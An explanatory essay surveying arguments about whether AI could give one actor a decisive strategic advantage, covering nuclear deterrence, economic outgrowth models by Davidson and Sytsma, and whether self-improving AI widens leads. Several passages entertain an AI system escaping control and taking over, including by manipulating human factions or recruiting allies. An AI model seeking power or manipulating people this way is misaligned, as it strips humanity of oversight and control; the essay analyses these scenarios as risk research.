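# How AI Could Give One Actor a Decisive Strategic Advantage, and Why the Case Has Not Convinced Skeptics

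## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and which routes to it are distinctive to AI?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other actor in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The idea became prominent in arguments about national policy in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published essays urging the United States and its allies to reach powerful AI first and use it to gain military superiority. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. People who fear that an AI system could escape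 control and take over rely on the same idea, except that the AI system would hold the advantage instead of a state. Both arguments depend on a causal account of how a lead in AI would become power over everyone else.

### The definition and some weaker claims

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever does so. He uses a separate term, "singleton", for a world in which one decision-making agency actually stands at the top and can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

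*Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that whether a technology provides such an advantage depends on the era. One that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might provide very little advantage today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. A state or an AI that could kill most of humanity but would perish in the attempt would be extremely dangerous, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

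Later writers have defined the term differently. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, use a version in which the holder secures its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, narrows it to the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The narrow version is easier to test, but it replaces the goal with one means of reaching it, since a state that had disarmed its rivals would still have to make them obey and stop them from rearming.

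Much of the talk about "winning" AI concerns military superiority, which is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. The United States already has military superiority over Russia. Its economy is about 15 times as large and its conventional forces are far stronger, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast, yet its leverage over Moscow has firm limits. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI risk, counts Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as cases where superiority failed even against much weaker opponents. That is too sweeping for Iraq, where American forces did remove the government, but the years that followed support his point by showing that beating an army does not guarantee control of the country. His other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants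 have stone-age tools and have met outsiders with violence. It is a poor guide to a contest between great powers, since any modern navy could take the island by force. Outsiders hold back because they have moral objections to doing so and nothing to gain.

A decisive strategic advantage is much harder to gain over a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War either superpower could expect the other to destroy it in response to an attack. States protect this ability by spreading their weapons among hardened silos, submarines, bombers and, in Russia and China, road-mobile missile trucks, so that an attacker has to find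 and destroy nearly all of them at once. A defender can deter an attack without being able to win the war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose one major city to it. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear powers as a "balance of nerves", which favors the side that cares more and will run more risk. States will run very large risks to protect their territory or the survival of their regime. Most routes to a decisive strategic advantage therefore have to defeat the second strike or win without provoking it.

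Two further terms differ mainly in how they treat that obstacle. Katzke and Futerman use *decisive military advantage* for what superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work) would give its first developer over states without it, if two conditions hold. The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid, because rivals who saw gradual improvement could either build their own systems and keep pace or intervene to stop the project. The leap must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions without arguing for them, because they want to show that a race would be self-defeating even if both were met. Their paper is therefore not evidence that such an advantage is attainable, though people on both sides of the debate could easily cite it that way.

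*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage by whether nuclear deterrence survives. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays in place. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. Sensors that exposed every submarine, or a missile shield that stopped every warhead, would be steps toward such a monopoly. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage.

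### Four claims inside one argument

Advocates of an AI race tend to defend a single conclusion and leave its premises implicit. Mateusz takes the argument apart into four theses, framed around the United States:

- The *theoretical* thesis: it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. Nothing follows about how hard that is or when it could happen.
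- The *practical* thesis: the United States can develop it in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment.
- The *beneficial hegemony* thesis: it would be good for the United States to get there first, other things being equal.
- The *race* thesis: an effort to build such AI is the country's best bet for making its values prevail, even after rivals have reacted.

A reader can doubt the argument at any of these points. Patell and Guest do so near the start, calling it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because the attacker would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Mateusz doubts the practical thesis. He argues that the longer the project takes, the more chance and unforeseen events will decide who finishes first. Even if the first three theses are true, rivals might start a race of their own or, in the extreme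 case, attack before the project is complete. If the practical thesis is false, racing could leave both sides in a more heavily armed version of the Cold War stalemate.

The routes from AI to dominance are relevant to the theoretical and practical theses, but findings about submarines or software could not settle whether American hegemony would be good.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the steps by which adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect better AI to lead to world domination. AI first takes over AI research, so that even a small lead widens. The leader then uses its AI to design and mass-produce weapons and defences, until it can neutralise its opponents cheaply and at little risk. Finally, it shuts down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and makes its position permanent. Two other schools dispute this. Adherents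 of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace and power of AI but expect people to lose control of it. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, in some versions nearly all of it, without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest. One can therefore expect very capable AI and still doubt that it leads to a decisive strategic advantage.

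### What AI adds to an ordinary gain in productivity

Becoming more productive does not normally bring world domination within reach. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, hosted by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars, which is less than the world's armed forces have. At 10,000 times, it would command ten trillion, still a modest fraction of world output. Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed rapidly. Some of the world's most powerful corporations now back projects that aim at superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, so these projects start with more than the team in his example. But his challenge remains to explain what AI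 has that a better steam engine lacks.

One distinctive feature of AI is that it can be copied. A country that wants twice as many engineers has to spend decades educating them, while the owner of a capable AI system needs only more chips to run it on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as turning capital into labour. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of defence contractors, who must find staff with security clearances. This requirement shrinks the hiring pool and raises wages, whereas an AI would need to be cleared only once.

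Copying AI systems could also change research. Trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem has nearly always cost too much. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that cheap AI attempts can be worth running even when each has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. The advantage would then go to whoever has abundant computing power, and scarce experts would matter less. This works best when it is easy to check which attempt succeeded, as with a program that can simply be run, and less well for something like a method for finding submarines, which has to be tested at sea.

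AI can also work much faster than people. Committees, procurement and shipbuilding limit how quickly rivals can adapt, so a leader whose research took weeks instead of years might finish it before they had agreed on a response. However, the leader would face similar delays in putting its research to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

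The prospect that AI improves itself is more unusual. KatjaGrace asked readers why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money grows at a steady rate. One replied that using intelligence to improve one's own cognitive architecture is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, which seems steady to people living through it, would look explosive to a premodern society. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement are arguably already visible in the use of AI coding agents for AI engineering. It remains unclear whether the process would run away, and Mateusz lists what nobody yet knows about it, including the conditions it requires and the limits it would meet.

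Another possible advantage of AI is unity of purpose. Every human organisation has to pay, persuade and supervise people who have their own interests, and any of them may refuse an order or leak a plan. Copies of one AI system might share an aim from the outset, so a million of them could act almost as one agent. However, copies with different tasks and information could still work against each other.

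Finally, rivals may build a leader's AI into their own institutions. Many governments may come to run offices, banks and power grids on foreign AI models, even though none would buy its army's command system from an enemy. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, treats such dependence as a supply-chain risk that countries without their own AI accept. It gives the supplier access to their institutions, which selling them cheaper steel never did. This route works best against countries that could not have resisted much anyway. China builds its own systems and has strong reasons to keep American ones out of its ministries.

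Several of these properties also work against the leader. A spy can copy whatever an AI system's owner can, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep rough military parity if AI spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Technological leads usually end through this kind of diffusion, whether by trade, imitation, theft or independent invention.

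### A state, a small group or an AI system

The holder of the advantage could be a state, a small group of people, or an AI system acting on its own behalf. They would start from very different positions, since a state already has an army, a territory and taxpayers. Participants in KatjaGrace's discussion argued over whether the United States briefly held a decisive strategic advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought the country could have taken over the world by using them ruthlessly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. KatjaGrace commented that even if the country could have taken over the world, any small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

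A small group would therefore have to capture a state's machinery or make it unnecessary. An AI system would begin with even less, though it might not need to fight openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, imagined a takeover that looks like a world war between human factions, with the AI manipulating events or advising one side. He cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men as a precedent. Other participants objected that European diseases and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to the Spanish victory, which makes the conquest weaker evidence of what superior technology can do alone. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies too.

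Some actors would also need more certainty of success than others before attempting to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One participant remarked that the American government would probably have declined even odds of hegemony or destruction, while an AI indifferent to risk might accept them. Mateusz makes the related point that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to reorder world politics reliably for one government at a moral cost that government would accept. An argument that AI could seize power therefore does not automatically show that a state could use AI to do so.

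### Five conditions and seven routes

Together, the definitions and cases give a checklist. A route that fails any item may still lead to great power or great harm, but not to a decisive strategic advantage.

1. A lasting lead: the actor stays ahead for long enough to turn better AI into power, despite copying, theft and independent invention.
2. A specified capability: proponents can say what the AI would enable its holder to do, and by what means.
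3. Deployment before rivals adapt: the capability is in working order before countermeasures, meaning changes in rivals' forces, technology or behaviour, restore their safety.
4. Enough confidence to act: the holder trusts a capability that it could never fully rehearse, and trusts it enough to accept what failure would cost.
5. Lasting control: rivals end up subject to the holder's will and remain so, where mere damage would leave them free to recover or retaliate.

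Meeting some of these conditions makes others harder to meet. The longer a leader tests a capability to gain confidence in it, the more time its rivals have to adapt.

Proposals in the literature fall into seven routes, several of which could work together. One actor's economy might outgrow the rest of the world's. AI that improves AI might turn a lead of months into a decisive one, mostly by strengthening the other routes. A disarming strike might destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. AI-run cyber operations might disable a rival state. An actor with superior persuasion and strategy might win without a war. AI workforces might replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation people in power have always needed. Superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody can yet describe. The economic route is the least exotic because it depends only on growth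 that rivals cannot match, not on a new weapon.

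## Could the leader in AI simply outgrow the rest of the world?

An economic head start does not normally widen, because two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today and both double every 30 years, roughly as countries have in recent history, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Faster growth alone would not change this. Suppose AI raises growth from 3% a year to 10%, and one country gets there a year before everyone else. It gains about 7% on its rivals during that year, and once they also grow at 10% the gap stays at 7%. To outgrow the world, a leader must either delay its rivals' speedup for a long time or have growth that keeps accelerating.

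In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that fully automated labour could push growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the output of the leading countries would "trounce those behind". This prediction depends mainly on how long rivals would have to wait for the technology. An economy that grows at 30% a year for ten years gains about tenfold on one that grows at 3%. But if the slower economy also reaches 30% after one year, the leader gains only 26% on it, and if that takes three years, the leader doubles its relative size. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories tighten their security very soon.

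### Growth that accelerates

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he labels speculative, argues that economic growth would accelerate once AI and robots could turn capital into both mental and physical labour. More output would then buy more labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would rise as the economy got larger.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gave a historical argument for taking this seriously. He described a similar loop over most of the last 10,000 years, in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output supported more people. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and output per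 person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI systems that replaced workers and researchers would restore the loop. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Most economists are more doubtful. In a survey he cited, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100, although the survey did not mention advanced AI.

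In the simplest equation for accelerating growth, the growth rate is proportional to output, so output Y rises at a rate of k × Y², where k is a constant. If output starts at Y₀, it reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years. The denominator eventually reaches zero and output becomes infinite, a point known as a singularity. No real economy could reach that point, but the equation can show how a lead changes before then.

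Output on this curve is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. If the leader has s years left, a follower one year behind on the same curve has s + 1, so the leader's output is (s + 1) / s times the follower's.

| Years left for the leader | Time until its output next doubles | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 |
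| 0.1 | 18 days | 11 |
| 0.01 | 2 days | 101 |

The follower is always exactly one year behind, but because growth keeps accelerating, that year puts the leader further and further ahead in output. The lead matters little until output doubles in much less than a year, and nearly all of the advantage comes in the last few weeks of the acceleration. If a shortage of energy or materials stops the acceleration a year before it would otherwise end, the leader ends up only two or three times as rich as the follower.

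It is more realistic to assume that growth speeds up for a while and then settles at some maximum rate. A one-year lead then produces a hundredfold gap only if the economy ends up doubling about every eight weeks, including its factories, mines and power stations as well as its software. Davidson thinks this may be possible at the limit of technology, but he expects physical capital to take about a year to double soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. At that pace, a one-year lead produces a twofold gap.

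He gets a much larger gap, even with slower growth, by assuming a larger initial lead. An economy 50% bigger than its rival is about 14 years ahead of it at today's 3% growth. If both later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The United States has about 25% of world output and China about 20%, so by the same calculation the United States is seven or eight years ahead and would end up roughly 14 times as large. But this assumes that each country has to grow from its own resources, and a rival that can buy or copy the leader's machines does not have to wait years to develop them.

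If the United States went its own way with 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore puts the threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world at more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach it, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold around the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The precedent is weaker than it looks because, in his figures, Britain's share rose only from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. Most of the world's customers, workers and raw materials were still outside Britain after that rise, whereas an economy that starts with a quarter of world output would have to overtake nearly everyone else. Davidson also says the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but his figures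 add up to barely 50%, so losing even one member could put the bloc below the threshold.

### How hard the leader would have to try

Even a very large lead might not last. When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, its rivals keep growing until they reach the same limits. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, before its rivals catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after its rivals had matched its technology.

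This would make existing dominance permanent but would not necessarily create it. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Forethought leaves open whether that is possible. Other countries would also have a strong reason to resist if they understood that the claims would permanently settle the balance of power.

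A single company would face a harder version of the same problem. Davidson imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion. At his estimate of one doubling a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the calculation should start from the more capable AI available after a burst of self-improvement. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still considers it unlikely.

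Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable exports and accept lower growth now for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this in normal circumstances, because its companies compete with one another and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. He sees two exceptions. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls on AI chips into a broader effort to leave authoritarian states behind.

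The alliance could itself split. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join should wonder whether they will be dropped next. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply is convincing for a country but doesn't apply to an alliance, and an alliance with a bare majority of world output needs all its members to trust one another.

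### When a lead feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the competition in more detail. The title refers to an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer contest it. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI and production methods are, the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does across each economy, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy that limit deployment.

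The gaps affect one another. Better technology leads to wider deployment, and wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology. The leader can spend the extra income on hardware, which lets it deploy still more. In the other direction, imitation and the spread of knowledge shrink the gaps. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, two equations describe the result, with each gap measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs:

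- Change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- Change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The letters a and d describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means that the gap closes. At a = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves every five years. A positive a means that better AI speeds up further AI improvement, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion, and it guarantees that the gaps will grow. The letter b measures how much deployment improves technology, and c measures how much deployment increases as technology improves.

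The gaps can also grow without an intelligence explosion. If a and d are both negative, this happens when b × c is greater than a × d, that is, when the two kinds of progress reinforce each other faster than imitation erodes the gaps. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.9. Then b × c is 0.81 and a × d is only 0.04, so the lead widens even though each gap would shrink quickly on its own. In another, where AI progress has stalled, b × c is 0.005 and a × d is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

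A leader that keeps deploying more AI eventually runs short of hardware. After that, it can widen its lead only by earning more, building more data centres and learning from the AI it runs on them. Hardware shortages slow the leader down, but they can also protect its lead, because a poorer rival cannot afford to build as much.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months and letting investment respond either quickly or slowly. The blocs converged in about 20% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster throughout. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged. The remaining runs also count as divergent,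 but the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years, which is not enough to let it dictate to its rival.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence-explosion term. All but two of the 82 runs without one depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. He drew each uncertain parameter uniformly, so that every value in its range was equally likely, and the range for a runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5% of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have included an intelligence explosion because of the range he chose. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, between 5% and 6% reached one, and more than half converged. If the chance of a positive a were one in ten, with everything else unchanged,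 about 13% of runs would reach a hundredfold gap instead of half. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for b and c have no empirical basis either. He chose them to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one.

The top of the range for a is also open to question. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. This gives the leader an extra rate of improvement of about 0.5 a year. But his equation multiplies this number by the technology gap, so the leader's extra speed keeps rising as it pulls ahead. Once its technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, its extra speed in the model is higher than the original estimate implies.

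Sytsma's treatment of catching up also favors divergence. Each parameter stays constant within a run, so a follower doesn't learn proportionately faster when there is more to copy. He notes that if catch-up did intensify as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge, and gaps that would otherwise grow forever would become very large but finite.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains. In runs without an intelligence explosion, the weak version prevented a hundredfold gap 30% of the time, the medium version 68% and the strong version 93%. With an intelligence explosion, the figures fell to 3%, 6% and 12%, and where the policy failed, it delayed the gap by about a year at most. A milder policy of limiting the leader's sales in other countries prevented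 10% to 19% of hundredfold gaps without an intelligence explosion and fewer than 1% with one.

Denial worked better when it started earlier. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it started early enough. The results for runs with and without an intelligence explosion differ partly because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, so a stays positive in most runs that began with an intelligence explosion. The percentages for runs without one are based on only about 80 cases. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may also have little power to cut off the leader's supplies, unless it controls something the leader cannot replace.

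### Bottlenecks, trade and copying

Accelerating growth requires AI and machines to replace nearly all human work. Davidson's 2021 report lists the objection that a few tasks which resist automation might hold back everything else. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, one of which only a person can do. If AI does the other nine instantly, the same workforce makes ten times as much, but its output then stops rising until someone automates the last hour. If the United States alone had this tenfold gain, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 77%. Once the other countries adopted the same AI, the shares would return to where they began.

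Sytsma largely avoids this problem by assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix he lets AI replace people less perfectly and finds that a self-reinforcing lead remains possible, though its size and timing change. In his formula the drag from human labour fades as the amount of AI grows, which is true if AI can do every job at some cost. If some necessary work requires a person, however, adding more AI helps less and less. How much of the economy consists of such work, and for how long, matters more to this route than the exact length of the AI lead.

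No country makes everything it needs. The semiconductor industry depends on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced circuits. Forethought considers a case in which the United States stops trading and every economy, including the American one, temporarily shrinks to a third of its size. The American share of world output would not change, and Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss if growth were fast enough to recover it soon.

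How soon an economy recovers from such a loss depends on how fast it is already growing. Recovery takes about seven weeks if the economy doubles every month, 19 months if it doubles every year, and 37 years at today's 3% growth. Assuming that every country loses equally also favors the leader. If the leader left the network and lost much more than the countries that stayed, an economy doubling every year could be set back by more than a twelve-month AI lead. Davidson considers gradual separation more likely than a sudden break. Gradual separation would do less economic damage, but it would give rivals years to notice and find other suppliers. Sytsma's model cannot settle the question because it does not represent trade in goods between the blocs.

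Davidson thinks the most serious objection to his argument is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread in the same way. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released a comparable model. Customers of an AI service can also train their own models on its outputs, and rivals can take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

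The leader's own companies would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and skilled workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to instruct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep much of the profit, but a single company could charge monopoly prices and might refuse to help foreigners copy its products. The outcome would therefore depend partly on competition policy.

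Copying might still be too slow. If the leader's engineers worked 100 times as fast as people do now, a product that a foreign company took six months to dissect would be 50 years out of date by ordinary standards. But the foreign company would probably have AI too, even if it was months old, and could use it to study the product. How quickly others can copy the leader therefore depends heavily on how much better the newest AI is than the version a few months behind it, and that gap depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself.

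### Wealth against a nuclear deterrent

Even if the leader overcame all of this and produced 99% of the world's goods, it would still have to make other countries obey. Sytsma explicitly does not equate his decisive economic advantage with the power to coerce, and Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. Before nuclear weapons, a country with a much larger economy could usually build an army that a smaller country could not resist. A secure nuclear arsenal lets the smaller country resist, which is why America's far larger economy gives it only limited leverage over Russia.

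Wealth would still bring influence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion, and a country with most of the world's output could buy the loyalty of neutral states, cut rivals off from its technology and outspend them in any conventional arms race. These measures could isolate a nuclear power, but they would not give the leader control over what that power does at home.

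Aschenbrenner argues that a large enough economy could pay to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines robot factories turning out billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, enough to aim thousands of interceptors at each opposing missile. These figures are consistent for a rival with 1,000 missiles, though only an economy transformed by automation could afford so many interceptors. He acknowledges that frictions could slow things down. But quantity does not help if interceptors fail to detect a missile or are in the wrong place, and the rival can respond by building different weapons. Growth would supply the money and the factories, but success would still depend on whether the rival's nuclear forces could survive what the leader built.

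The leader would also need time. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. A rival would keep its arsenal meanwhile and could see the factories going up. But growth gives rivals no obvious moment to fight. Governments threaten war over invasions and blockades, but one seems unlikely to risk nuclear retaliation because a competitor's output had doubled again. Rivals would have a clearer reason to act once the leader began building a missile shield, and they could still retaliate until the shield worked.

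## Can AI that improves AI turn a lead of months into a decisive one?

To make a new AI model, researchers look for ways to make training cheaper or more effective, write the code, run experiments on some of the company's chips, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next big training run. If an AI system does part of this work, the next model arrives sooner. If that model is better at research, it does more of the work on its successor, which arrives sooner still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system designs and develops its successor on its own. No company has reached that point, but a lead could become decisive without it. The leader would only have to speed up enough that a rival a few months behind could no longer compete, and the rival would have to stay a few months behind.

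### What a month of lead is worth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the time horizon has doubled every 129 days, or a little over four months, since 2023.

If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, a laboratory with a seven-month lead is 1.75 doublings ahead, and its AI can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's. The gap is larger if the rival is now where the leader was seven months ago, but AI has made the leader's research three times as fast throughout those months. The calendar lead is still seven months, but the leader has made 21 months of ordinary progress. That puts it 5.25 doublings ahead, so its AI can handle tasks about 38 times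 as long as its rival's.

A 38-fold advantage in time horizon does not make an army 38 times as strong. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the measure covers only coding tasks, on which AI companies concentrate, and METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable. Horizons have already grown about 30,000-fold, from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia. Yet a country with the AI of 2026 has no obvious way to disarm a nuclear power that has only the AI of 2019.

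The gap could still matter a great deal if it spans an important threshold. If the follower's AI can do one day's work unaided, a 38-fold gap means the leader's AI can do nearly two months' work, which might be enough for a whole research project. The same gap would not matter if the follower's AI could do one second's work and the leader's could do 38 seconds'.

### Secrets that escape at human speed

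The calculation holds only if the follower does not catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader might well stay ahead. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects making steady progress. He still put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at more than 30%.

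Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that at several points in the last 300 years one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got that far ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years, and leads of that size are common in technology.

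The leader then has to keep its discoveries to itself for that long. Kokotajlo expected this to be possible because leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. A spy would still need time to get hired and win people's trust, and an employee would still need time to decide to leak a secret. He also saw no reason for investors to become 10 to 100 times as impatient, since AI companies already go years without a profit. Britain tried to keep the machines of the early Industrial Revolution secret by law and failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than a single company.

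The argument has some force even if rivals regularly steal the leader's models, because a stolen model goes out of date sooner when progress is faster. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model every six months and makes no progress of its own. At the ordinary pace, the leader gets at most 1.5 doublings ahead before the next theft, a factor of 2.8. At three times that pace, it gets up to 4.5 doublings ahead, a factor of about 23.

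Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone's research becomes three times as fast, a rival that would have needed seven months to match a stock of secret ideas needs only ten weeks. In that case the factor stays at 3.4 instead of rising to 38.

He compared the race to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This describes projects that rely only on their own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to everyone, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only a little, and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

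Kokotajlo concluded that this effect makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely the more widely research is spread. He still thought that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for a company to gain one. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing where the leader's speed comes from. If it comes from better AI that only the leader can use, the capability gap widens and the calendar lead can survive, but that lead shrinks if the speed comes from chips, published research and tools that every laboratory can buy.

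Rivals could also pool their discoveries. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because he thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition would have to keep its work secret from the leader, or the leader would benefit from it too. These problems would be smaller if chips mattered more than talent, since governments can count chips and share access to them. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to "win a war handily", but he doubted that a company could.

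### Theft, imitation and chips

Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as an example of how slowly stolen knowledge spreads. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But the spies could not send home plutonium along with the bomb's design, so the Soviet Union had to build reactors to make its own. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who steals it and has enough chips can run it almost at once.

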